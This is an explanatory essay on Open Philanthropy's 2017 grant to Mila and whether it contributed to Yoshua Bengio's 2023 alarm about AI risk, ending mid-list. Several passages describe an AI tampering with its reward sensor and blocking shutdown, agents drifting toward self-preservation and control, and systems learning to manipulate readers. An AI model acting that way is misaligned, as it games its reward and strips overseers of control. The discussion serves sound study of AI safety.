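# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Mila and Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI risk

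## The funder, the scientist and the question of influence

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI. In July 2017 the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy announced $2.4 million over four years for research on risks from advanced AI at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio led. In 2023 Bengio began to warn publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe and turned his own research to preventing one. It is hard to establish whether the grant helped to change his mind, although the timing suggests that it did.

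### Bengio and Mila

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are layers of simple computing elements joined by connections of varying strength, or "weights". A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network reliably labels pictures of cats as "cat", without anyone writing out the rules for recognizing one. In the early 2000s most computer scientists doubted that this approach would achieve much. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'* lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun among the few who kept working on it. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

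Some of Bengio's best-known work contributed to the large language models that later alarmed him. In 2000 he published a method for representing the meaning of words as long lists of numbers, and his group later developed a form of "attention", which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay about his change of mind, Bengio notes that attention gave rise to the Transformer, the design used in large language models.

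When the prize came, Hinton worked at Google and LeCun at Facebook. Bengio had stayed a professor, though he also took money from companies. In November 2016 Google gave $3.37 million to him and seven colleagues, more than any private company had given them before, according to VentureBeat's *Google forms Montreal AI research group*, and IBM, Samsung and Intel had backed him earlier. When Open Philanthropy made its grant in 2017, it was one of several funders.

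Mila was then the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a university research group that had grown out of a laboratory Bengio founded in 1993. Seven professors, including Bengio, led it, and five more researchers were associate members. That same year it expanded into a partnership with McGill University. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) ranked it among the very top deep learning groups in academia and noted that many of the most talented researchers in the field had spent time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or companies.

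### What the worry is about

*Human-level AI* means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so their *timelines*, or estimates of when it will arrive, differ partly because they have different systems in mind. Open Philanthropy preferred a term that avoids the comparison with people. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote of "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), meaning AI that brings on a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

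*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to act on the goals that people have in mind. This is hard because of how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-reward behavior becomes more likely. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 post arguing for funding this work, Karnofsky illustrated the gap with a program that the AI company DeepMind had trained to play Atari games. Its reward was the game score, and it played many of the games very well. A far more capable system operating outside a video game might get a high score by altering the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, and then keeping people from switching the system off or undoing the change. This would be a correct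 solution to the training problem, but not one that anyone wanted.

The last step of that example leads to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. This can happen without programmers building in a drive to survive. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explains that a system trained to pick actions by their chance of reaching a goal will tend to keep itself running and gain control over its surroundings, because both help with almost any goal. He adds that when he writes that such systems "seek" something, he is using shorthand for behavior produced by training and makes no claim about consciousness. That same month he told the news agency AFP that humanity was already "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer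 Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

*Catastrophic risk* covers harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Such harm can come from loss of control or from deliberate misuse. For example, a government or a terrorist group might use AI to develop a weapon it could not otherwise have had. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement, quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

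Well before 2023, Bengio took seriously the harms that AI does on a smaller scale than catastrophe, such as discrimination by biased software. He started discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and he supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 he changed his view of catastrophic risk, which he had until then placed in a distant future.

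### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), a month before it announced the grant to Mila, but its money still came largely from Tuna and Moskovitz. On November 18, 2025, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes the staff as having worked for most of the organization's history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By the time it changed its name, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025), most famously to global health and farm animal welfare. It had been funding work on AI safety since 2015.

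Open Philanthropy, which also funds malaria vaccines, picks its causes by three criteria: how much is at stake, how few others are working on the problem, and whether money can help. In judging the stakes for AI, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He expected the results to be mostly good, thought the dangers did not apply to the AI systems of 2016, and doubted that a globally catastrophic accident was likely. But the possible harm was so large that even a low probability made AI stand out from every other cause the organization had looked at.

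The third criterion had held him back for years because transformative AI might be more than a century away, and safety work on a technology nobody has invented yet could easily be wasted. He changed his mind after many conversations about open technical problems, including the tampered reward sensor, that researchers could start working on with existing methods.

The second criterion helps explain the grant to Mila, in Montreal. A handful of organizations worked on catastrophic risk from AI in 2016, and Karnofsky saw little overlap between their staff and the people with real experience in mainstream machine learning. He wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, but he felt that their field gave them little incentive to do so. Bengio was about as prominent a researcher as the funder could have found. Open Philanthropy's published aims for the grant were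 more technical safety research and more people who understood both machine learning and the risks. They did not include changing Bengio's own views, though the funder hoped that programs of this kind would set an example for the wider field.

### The main events in order

- **About 2013:** Bengio becomes interested in the risks of AI, going by Bengio's later recollection in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.
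- **May 2016:** Open Philanthropy declares risks from advanced AI a major priority for the year.
- **July 2017:** Open Philanthropy announces the grant to Mila.
- **2019:** The computer scientist Stuart Russell publishes *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping control of AI, which Bengio has read in draft.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March to May 2023:** Bengio signs an open letter for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and then the statement on extinction.
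- **June 2025:** Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design.
- **February 2026:** The second International AI Safety Report appears, with Bengio as chair, as told in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Canada and Germany award LawZero C$300 million, The Korea Times reports.

### Four possible answers

Did the 2017 grant contribute to Bengio's shift in 2023? That year, he came to believe that catastrophe was possible within years, and he changed what he did with his time. In his August 2023 essay, he recalled that he had previously thought it good that some people studied AI safety but was quite content to continue his own research. By the autumn of 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he was calling the change a "big pivot" and telling an interviewer that he should have seen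 some of the most serious risks earlier.

Four answers are possible:

1. **The shift needed the grant.** Had Open Philanthropy given Mila nothing, Bengio would have met ChatGPT, been impressed, and gone on as before.
2. **The grant made the shift earlier or more likely.** He might have come round anyway, but perhaps in 2025, or perhaps only if someone else had pressed him.
3. **The grant made his later safety work more effective and left his beliefs alone.** ChatGPT changed his mind, say, but by then he had students and colleagues who knew the safety literature, so he could start work sooner.
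4. **The grant made no difference to any of this.** It may have paid for good research all the same.

People tend to argue about the first and last answers, but the middle two are also claims about contribution, and both could be true. A grant can contribute to a change without being necessary for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bengio had a 70 percent chance of turning to catastrophic risk in 2023 with the grant and a 60 percent chance without it. Then the grant contributed something, but he would probably have turned to catastrophic risk anyway.

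### Why the order of events proves so little

Any effect of the grant is the difference between what happened and a *counterfactual* history in which Open Philanthropy never gave the money but everything else up to mid-2017 stayed the same. We can't observe that second history, so any claim about it is an inference. The fact that the grant came first is very weak support for such a claim, since at least three other explanations fit the same dates.

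One possible explanation is **coincidence**, meaning that Bengio's 2017 safety grant and his change of mind in 2023 had separate causes. Bengio himself says he changed his mind because ChatGPT and GPT-4 drastically shortened his timeline. If eminent researchers with no link to Open Philanthropy became alarmed in the same months, there is less reason to credit the grant.

Another possibility is that the grant and Bengio's later alarm about AI had a **common cause**. One candidate is the rapid progress of deep learning in the 2010s. It helped persuade Karnofsky that AI was worth a large bet, and Bengio writes that the technology's move from universities into industry got him thinking much more about its effects on society. A more specific candidate appears in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong. One commenter remembered Bengio as "pretty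 dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier and credited his change of attitude to a conference that year hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. This is one person's recollection, but if it is right, the conference could have made Bengio more willing to take the grant in 2017 and more easily alarmed in 2023, without the grant causing the alarm.

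The remaining explanation is **prior interest**, meaning that Bengio got the money because he already cared about AI risk. Funders look for people who share their concerns, so if Open Philanthropy chose well, its grantees would be more worried about AI than other scientists even if the grants changed no one's opinions. Before it paid out anything, Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own, which is direct evidence of such a choice. According to a reply in the LessWrong thread, David Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, ran safety meetups at Mila and had done a good deal to interest Bengio in the subject.

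It is unclear how deep that interest went. In the introduction to a 2023 FAQ on catastrophic risk, Bengio wrote that he had been "interested in the topic for about a decade". But the same passage goes on to mention discrimination and the concentration of power, so he may have meant the ethics of AI in general. That would also be easier to reconcile with the account of the commenter who found him dismissive in about 2014.

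None of these accounts rules out a contribution from the grant. A grant can strengthen an existing interest, and conversations Bengio had in 2018 may have made it easier for ChatGPT to frighten him. A case for the grant's influence would have to identify something that reached Bengio and that he would probably have missed without the grant, such as a student it supported, an idea it paid someone to work out, or a meeting it brought about.

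## What the 2017 grant provided and how it came about

### The money and the terms

Open Philanthropy split the $2.4 million between two universities. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal got $1.6 million, or $400,000 a year, which was the extra amount Bengio had told Open Philanthropy he could use productively on AI safety. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, professors at McGill University and associate members of Mila, got $800,000, or $200,000 a year between them, which matched their own estimate.

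The grant was as large as Bengio said it could usefully be. In November 2016 he was already supervising 25 students and five postdoctoral researchers, according to VentureBeat, and a professor can't move thirty people onto a new subject just because there is money for it. His figure is therefore a poor measure of how much he cared about AI risk, although someone who expected a catastrophe within years might well have asked for more.

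Bengio had presented several possible directions for safety research, with initial ideas about how to pursue them. Under the grant's terms, he could drop any of these directions. Because the field was so new, Open Philanthropy wanted him to be able to switch to whatever safety project later looked most promising. It also wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with others in the field, including its technical advisers and other grantees.

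Some of those advisers had reservations about Bengio's plan. After talking to them, Open Philanthropy judged parts of it "quite likely to be valuable" and was less sure of the rest, but it expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he did exactly what he had proposed. It thought researchers in a young field were bound to disagree about what was promising. In 2016 it had also given $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on risks from advanced AI, despite its own "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda. It later gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, about twice as much per year as it gave Mila. The announcement of the Mila grant doesn't list Bengio's proposals or the advisers' objections, so readers can't tell from it whether the advisers doubted his methods or thought he was working on the wrong dangers.

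Open Philanthropy planned to send staff to Montreal for several days in the first few months to meet Bengio's co-investigators. Its staff would talk to Bengio about his projects and results after six months and then once a year, about four times over four years, and would publish notes if a conversation warranted it. Open Philanthropy also intended to keep discussing the research agenda with him and his team until it had to decide whether to renew the grant.

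Open Philanthropy would probably renew the grant if its advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it had reached "a better mutual understanding" with Bengio about how his work was likely to be valuable. It would probably not renew if he was spending half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising. This gave him considerable freedom, since he could have spent 40 percent of the grant on work the funder thought unpromising and still stayed below that threshold.

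The grant's start and end dates are uncertain. Open Philanthropy wrote of "the conclusion of this grant in 2020", but a four-year grant that starts in mid-2017 ends in mid-2021. The yearly sums add up to the total only over four years, and Vipul Naik, who keeps a public database of donations, also lists a term of 48 months. Open Philanthropy may have been counting four yearly payments, the last in 2020, or it may have miscounted. It gave the award date as July 2017, and Naik puts the announcement on July 19, but Good Ventures' own entry for the grant gives May. Good Ventures may have committed the money in May and left the announcement for the summer.

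Naik's database, which he describes as preliminary, lists no renewal in 2020. The next Open Philanthropy grant to Mila it lists is from 2021, for $237,931. Open Philanthropy presented that grant as following its support of July 2017, but the money was for research on whether AI systems could be conscious and matter morally. Naik takes the grant as a sign that the funder was still satisfied with Mila, though he notes that it was much smaller and narrower. His interpretation seems generous when applied to the safety work. A later grant of $2 million over two years, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research*, is much closer to the original in size and purpose.

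### How the money was supposed to work

Open Philanthropy expected research from Mila, among other things. Bengio and his colleagues would have students work on safety problems, and their results would add to a field that had few. This could succeed whatever Bengio thought about AI catastrophe. For example, a method for stopping a system from tampering with its own reward is just as useful if the supervising professor expects human-level AI in 2100.

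Open Philanthropy began its case for the grant with Bengio's students. So many talented researchers passed through his lab that the funder considered him one of the best-placed people in the field to build a "talent pipeline" for AI safety. In such a pipeline, a student would come to Montreal to learn deep learning, find that funding was available for safety research, meet people who worked on it, and perhaps attend a workshop. A few years later, the student would take that interest to a company or another university.

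Hugo Larochelle, for example, took his PhD in Bengio's lab, worked at Twitter, and returned to Montreal in late 2016 to lead a new Google research group, as Mila and VentureBeat reported. Someone with a similar career who became concerned about safety as a student would have carried that concern into two companies. But students largely choose their own subjects, and a budget for safety research doesn't make anyone prefer it to machine translation. Any benefit would also have arrived late and mostly outside Mila, where it would be hard to trace back to the grant.

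The funder hoped Mila would set an example for the wider field, which mattered because concern about catastrophe from AI had a poor reputation among researchers. Bengio's student David Krueger later told Canadian parliamentarians that human extinction from AI had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If a lab as good as Bengio's published safety research that used ordinary machine learning methods, other researchers could do the same with less embarrassment. The funder also predicted that Bengio would become a valuable member of the safety research community and encourage his lab to join in, a hope that depended more than its others on his own choices.

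### Whether Bengio's own views were part of the plan

In all these plans, Bengio was to influence other people. Open Philanthropy wrote about him as someone who already agreed with it enough to be useful. The closest it came to aiming to change his beliefs was wanting "mutual understanding" before renewing the grant, and that concerned his research agenda. Bengio could have come to agree with the advisers about which experiments were worth running while still believing that human-level AI was many decades away. Since the understanding was to be mutual, the advisers might instead have come to share his opinion.

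The announcement is weak evidence of what the funder privately hoped for, though. Mila staff reviewed the text before publication, and publicly telling a famous scientist that the grant was meant to make him more frightened would have been tactless. Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to think about the risks, so he would presumably have been pleased if Bengio had become more worried. But nothing in the terms required or rewarded this, and the yearly conversations were meant to cover projects and results.

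Open Philanthropy's claim of "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own calls for the same caution. A funder may speak well of a new grantee's views out of politeness, and the phrase doesn't specify what they agreed about. Bengio might have accepted, for instance, that a badly chosen reward is a serious technical problem, but disagreed about how soon it could lead to disaster. The claim still makes it harder to believe that he was indifferent to safety when the money arrived. Open Philanthropy had met him and several of his students during its outreach to machine learning researchers, and it reported that he was excited to take part in its funding activities.

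### Mila's other funding

Open Philanthropy thought that Mila was "already fairly well-funded" and could make only limited use of more money. Google's 2016 grant to Bengio and seven colleagues, spread over three years, provided about US$1.1 million a year, compared with $600,000 a year from Open Philanthropy. The seven included Pineau and Precup, so all three professors named in the safety grant already had Google funding.

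Bengio's own group, however, may have received more from the safety grant than from Google. If Google had divided its money evenly, each of the eight would have received about $140,000 a year, much less than the $400,000 a year that Bengio and his co-investigators got for safety. An even split is only a guess, and Bengio, as the most famous of the eight, may well have received more than the others, but $400,000 a year was still a substantial sum for one professor's side project.

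Public funding was much larger. The Canadian government had promised C$200 million to three Montreal universities working on AI and big data, according to the 2016 article *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence*. In 2017 it added a $125 million national AI strategy, which made Mila one of three centers of excellence. Research & Development World reported that Facebook was also funding Mila. Google later renewed its support with close to $4 million over another three years, according to Mila.

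With so many backers, Bengio could probably have paid a few students to work on safety without Open Philanthropy. The 2017 grant added money that he could spend only on safety. Companies and governments were paying for AI research in general, and a professor with general funds has to choose safety over everything else the lab might do. A student at Mila who wanted to work on safety could now point to a budget for it. There was at least one other source of safety money. Naik's database lists, under AI safety, a 2017 award of about $7,650 from a small program called Effective Altruism Grants for a first piece of machine learning research at Mila. That might have supported one person for a few months.

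### David Krueger

The idea of a safety grant to Mila seems to have come at least partly from inside the institute. Krueger states in his CV that he assisted in sourcing and writing the grant. "Assisted" could mean anything from making an introduction to writing a full draft, and people rarely understate their achievements in a CV. But the claim is first-hand and specific, and it fits what else is known about him.

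Krueger told the parliamentarians that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and concluded that it might produce superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than people in every area, within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He already worried that such systems could cause human extinction, and he hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry. Instead he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He says he has talked about the danger at every chance for over a decade. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville as the researchers he worked with as a graduate student, so he had years of direct access to Bengio.

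Krueger gave his account long after the events, while campaigning for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. That gave him some reason to describe the field as having ignored the problem. The 2017 LessWrong thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* is useful because it dates from the time of the grant. One participant had heard a rumor that Krueger was among the main people pushing safety at Mila and asked for confirmation. Another replied "Yes" and described Krueger's meetups and his part in raising Bengio's interest. A third said Krueger was working with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, to help people enter the field, and had set up an online group to do so. All of this is hearsay. The person who answered "Yes" gave no source and may have been repeating what Krueger or his friends had said.

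The claim about the meetups is more credible than the claim about Bengio, because anyone at Mila could have seen whether the meetups took place. Only Bengio could say what had made him more interested, and he has since recalled paying little attention to Krueger's concerns. Both accounts may be true, since Bengio could have agreed that Krueger had found a worthwhile research topic, and put his name to a grant for it, without accepting Krueger's view of existential risk.

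If Krueger helped bring about the grant, some of the influence one might credit to Open Philanthropy belongs to him. He was at Mila before the money came and would have kept arguing with Bengio without it. He also says that he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Bengio signed. The grant might still have helped him, because a graduate student with an unfashionable interest is easier to ignore when nobody is funding it.

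### The conference in January 2017

The LessWrong commenter who remembered Bengio as dismissive in about 2014 credited Bengio's change of view to a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, from January 5 to 8, 2017. According to the *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the conference brought together AI researchers, entrepreneurs and others to discuss the future of AI, its economic effects, law and ethics, and to look for principles that everyone could accept. Bengio gave a talk called "Creating Human-Level AI", which a blogger picked out in *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) along with Stuart Russell's "Provably Beneficial AI".

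The institute published an interview with Bengio eleven days after the conference ended. When Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, asked him for the highlights, he started with the economists and what they had shown about automation, then turned to safe AI. The discussions had "left a strong impression" on him, and he found Russell's technical proposals "pretty inspiring". Conn suggested that he had not thought about AI safety quite as much before the conference, and Bengio answered "True."

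That partly supports the commenter. But Conn had suggested the answer to her interviewee, and she was interviewing him for the organization that had hosted the event, so he might have agreed out of politeness. The commenter may also have read the interview, which had been online for six months by then, in which case the two sources aren't independent.

Bengio thought that the conference participants had said too little about people misusing AI, and he found a presentation on military uses a needed "wake up call". He counted people who handle AI irresponsibly or for personal gain among the greatest dangers, and argued that a more equal society would reduce these dangers. He said that getting computers to follow human values was a hard question and that his group's machine learning methods would bring "a very different color" to it. He signed the principles that came out of the conference but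 objected to one that called on designers to ensure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values. He considered the principle's word "assured" too strong and preferred something like "we'll do our best". He did not mention extinction in the interview or say when he expected human-level AI.

The conference appears to have persuaded Bengio that safety was a real technical subject with interesting people working on it, which is enough to explain why a scientist would accept funding to work on the problem. That view was much milder than the alarm he expressed in 2023.

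Bengio also told Conn in the interview that the conference had been very useful "in the context of doing this grant" and had helped him understand a community he had not really known before. He did not name the grant, but he probably meant Open Philanthropy's, which was for safety research and which Good Ventures dated to May, only four months later. If so, the commenter had the order partly wrong, because Bengio was already working on the grant when he went to Asilomar. The conference could then have improved his proposal or strengthened his commitment, but it could not have given him the idea.

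This makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the grant. By January 2017 the prospect of a grant had given Bengio a reason to get to know safety researchers and listen to their arguments. If that prospect first made him take the subject seriously, Open Philanthropy had influenced him before it spent any money at Mila, and refusing the grant that summer would not have undone that influence. Only what came later, such as the students' projects and the yearly conversations, would have depended on the money.

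## What research the grant paid for

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, so acknowledgements are the best public evidence of what the 2017 grant paid for, though they show very little. Of nine papers from 2017 to 2020 by the grant's recipients, their students and other Mila researchers, two name Open Philanthropy. One, from Precup's group at McGill, is about AI systems that avoid risky situations while they learn. The other, by Bengio, is about consciousness.

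More than two papers may name the funder, because these groups published far more than nine in those years. Even so, several of the seven that don't name it look like the kind of work a safety grant would pay for.

Open Philanthropy also supported AI researchers in other ways, so a paper that acknowledges its funding wasn't necessarily paid for by the 2017 grant. Outside Mila, for example, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) acknowledges both an "Open Philanthropy Project Award" and an Open Philanthropy fellowship held by one contributor. The 2017 grant probably did fund the two Mila papers, because Bengio and Precup were named recipients and both papers appeared well before the funder's next known grant to Mila, in 2021.

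### The McGill share: safer options

A system trained by reinforcement learning may have to do something harmful before it learns not to. In *Safe Option-Critic*, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018) tried to reduce how often a system enters undesirable situations during learning. They worked with *options*, stretches of behavior that a system can choose as a unit. In their example, going to the market is an option, and the muscle twitches that get you there are the basic actions. An option has a set of situations where it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. In 2017, Precup and other colleagues had published option-critic, a method by which a system learns its own options, but it did not take safety into account.

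The new paper used surprise as a sign of danger. A system of this kind keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it will get after taking action a in situation s. After each step it can compare the estimate with what happened:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward it just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the estimates are good, δ averages about zero. But where results vary a lot from one visit to the next, individual errors stay large, sometimes above zero and sometimes below. Jain and colleagues defined the "controllability" of an option ω in situation s as the average squared error with a minus sign in front:

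C(s, ω) = −E[δ²]

They then trained the system to maximize reward and controllability together, measured at the situation and option it starts with:

J = E[Q(s₀, ω₀) + ψC(s₀, ω₀)]

The number ψ sets how much reward the system should give up for predictability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ψ is 0.05 and a system can choose between two options. The first has an expected reward of 10 and an average squared error of 100, so its total is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. The second has an expected reward of 8 and an average squared error of 4, so its total is 8 − 0.05 × 4 = 7.8, and the system chooses it. If ψ is zero, the method is ordinary option-critic and the system chooses the first option.

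When they worked out how the system should adjust to increase J, the penalty changed only how it picks actions within an option, and the rule for ending an option stayed the same. The penalty therefore promotes safety within each option separately, and the system relies on this to produce cautious behavior overall.

The clearest test used a simulated building with four rooms. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and ordinary squares earned nothing. A patch of slippery squares gave random rewards between −15 and 15, which average zero, so a system that maximizes only average reward has no reason to avoid the patch. Jain and colleagues ran 200 trials of 600 episodes each. Ordinary option-critic took the shortest route, across the patch. With ψ set to 0.05, the system went around it, and its total reward varied less from episode to episode. In a second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart,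 the right amount of caution also sped up learning.

The results on Atari games are less convincing. After training on 80 million frames, the best cautious version averaged 2,711 points in *Ms. Pac-Man*, compared with 2,285 for the ordinary version, and 925 compared with 761 in *Amidar*. In *Q\*bert* it averaged 17,642 compared with 16,881, a small gain given that the ordinary version's scores had a standard deviation of about 6,100 across games. The paper gives scores for four levels of caution, set by ψ, in each of the three games. The cautious version beat the ordinary one in six of those twelve cases, once by only five points. At the highest setting, its *Q\*bert* score fell to 298. Jain and colleagues attribute such failures to extreme risk aversion. Someone using the method would have to find the right value of ψ for each new task, which is a problem if finding it means making dangerous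 mistakes.

The paper places itself in the field of AI safety, citing the principles from the Asilomar conference and mentioning badly specified rewards and corrupted reward signals as open problems. But its method solves neither problem, because it takes the reward as given and penalizes only unpredictability. A system that tampered with its reward sensor, as in Karnofsky's example, would get a perfectly predictable reward, so δ would shrink toward zero, the penalty would vanish, and the tampering would count as very safe. The method could help keep a warehouse robot off a wet floor, but it has little to do with loss of control.

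Research on safe options has continued. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the probability that an option will break a safety rule, such as a ban on driving near a school during school hours. On a large simulated map, it committed 87 percent fewer violations than one comparison method and 83 percent fewer than another. This is more direct than penalizing surprise, because a driver can break a rule in a predictable way. This later work is at most weak evidence of the 2018 paper's influence.

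### Bengio's share: a paper on consciousness

Bengio published *The Consciousness Prior* in September 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant. In it he thanked four funders: NSERC (Canada's science research council), the research institute CIFAR, the Canada Research Chairs program, and the Open Philanthropy Project, as Open Philanthropy was then called.

In machine learning, a *prior* is an assumption that researchers build into a system before training it. Bengio's was that people think consciously about only a few concepts at a time. The sentence "the glass fell because the cat pushed it" mentions very little of what is in the room, but it explains the broken glass. A system built on this assumption would look for high-level concepts that it could connect in simple statements like this one.

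*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the idea to global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, and to the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, step-by-step thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized as System 1 and System 2. Bengio drew on both to describe what consciousness does, which is to act as a bottleneck that lets relevant information through and filters out distractions. This description doesn't settle whether a machine built this way would feel anything.

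None of this is safety research in the ordinary sense. Arguably, a system that reasons through a few named concepts would be easier for people to inspect, which would help them keep control of it. But the idea was also supposed to help machines reason and plan, which deep learning systems of the time did badly. If it had worked, it might well have brought human-level AI closer without making it any easier to control.

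Bengio may have regarded this as part of his safety agenda, since the grant's terms let him change direction. I think it more likely that he listed everyone who was funding him at the time.

 Two months is also very little time for a new grant to pay for much work.

Later research built on the idea without naming Open Philanthropy. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Bengio and his colleagues asked how a machine could learn which of two linked quantities causes the other. Altitude affects temperature, but heating a town doesn't change its altitude. From a single set of measurements, a model that predicts temperature from altitude may fit no better than one that predicts altitude from temperature. If the next measurements come from a more mountainous country, though, the first model only has to revise how common each altitude is, while the second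 has to revise everything, so the first should adapt faster.

They turned this difference in speed into a learning signal. Call the two quantities A and B, and let σ(g) be the system's belief, between 0 and 1, that A causes B. After each batch of new data the system adjusts the number g using this slope:

∂R/∂g = σ(g) − σ(g + Δ)

R measures how badly the system predicts the new data as it adapts, and Δ is the log-likelihood of the "A causes B" model minus that of its rival. If the "A causes B" model did better, Δ is positive and the slope is negative, so reducing R means raising g, which raises the belief that A causes B. In simulations where A was the cause, the belief rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 rounds. Those simulations involved just two variables, and the paper describes the work as only a first step.

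The 2019 acknowledgements list the same three Canadian funders as the consciousness paper and omit Open Philanthropy. The grant may have been paying for other things by then, or the omission may have been an oversight. The idea was well received by researchers interested in machine consciousness. The 2025 survey calls it an important step for that field, though the grant had a very different purpose.

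Bengio and his co-investigators received two thirds of the money, but the one paper clearly linked to their share is not about safety. If working on safety under the grant changed Bengio's mind, one would expect safety papers that he co-wrote and that acknowledge Open Philanthropy's funding. Such papers may exist among the many others from his group, but this one is not evidence that the grant changed his mind in that way.

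### Safety papers that don't name the funder

The paper closest to the worry about loss of control came from Bengio's student David Krueger. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) starts from the fact that a system can improve its results by changing the world it makes predictions about. For example, a news website might train a system to predict which articles people will click on. The system can get better at this by learning readers' tastes, as the website intends, or by showing articles that make those tastes narrower and easier to predict.

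Developers might hope to prevent this by rewarding a system only for immediate results, so that it gains nothing by influencing readers' future behavior. Krueger and his co-authors built a small test of whether that works. At each step, an agent could "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point but increased its reward on the next step by a full point. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect every time, and one that cooperates is pursuing a future benefit that its developers meant it to ignore.

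With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, the agents often cooperated. In this common technique, many agents learn side by side, and copies of the better ones replace the worse ones. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but an agent that happened to cooperate built up a better score over time, so the selection process favored it. The researchers could mostly prevent the cooperation by moving agents between environments, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. With ten agents and very frequent selection, though, the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

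They found something similar in a simulated news service. Population-based training made the system accurate sooner, but it also made the system change readers' interests faster. The extra change appeared only in the more capable systems, those with accuracy above 60 percent. This was a toy model with invented readers, so it doesn't show how often real news services do this. But it shows how a system can come to influence its surroundings without anyone designing it to, which is central to the argument about loss of control.

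Krueger and his co-authors thanked the safety teams at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for feedback, and a colleague for help with Google's computing infrastructure, but they named no funder. The 2017 grant may still have paid Krueger's salary for some of the time he spent on the paper, but the thanks to Google and DeepMind suggest that at least some of the work used their resources.

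Precup's group also produced a paper that fits the grant better than *Safe Option-Critic* does. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) deals with a machine that has to work out what people want by watching an expert. Usually several different reward functions would explain the expert's behavior equally well, and the machine can't tell which is right. The paper's answer is to choose the behavior with the best worst case:

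max over μ, min over w, of μ · w

Here w is a list of how good or bad each feature of the environment is, and it must fit what the expert did. μ is a list of how much of each feature the machine encounters when it behaves in a given way. In one experiment, an expert crossed a small grid with four kinds of terrain. The machine then had to cross a much larger grid with a fifth kind that the expert had never met. It avoided the fifth kind completely, while a comparison system that guessed a value for it did not. When the researchers gave a machine a second expert who had passed an unfamiliar object without harm, it learned that it could pass the object too.

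This is closer to alignment because the machine treats its own reward as uncertain. But it is far from a system that might resist correction, since the method needs a list of relevant features in advance and an expert to demonstrate them. The preprint has no acknowledgements before its references, so it doesn't show who paid for the work.

The other candidates fit less well or name other funders:

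- *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), from Pineau's group, is about learning within safety limits. It credits NSERC alone.
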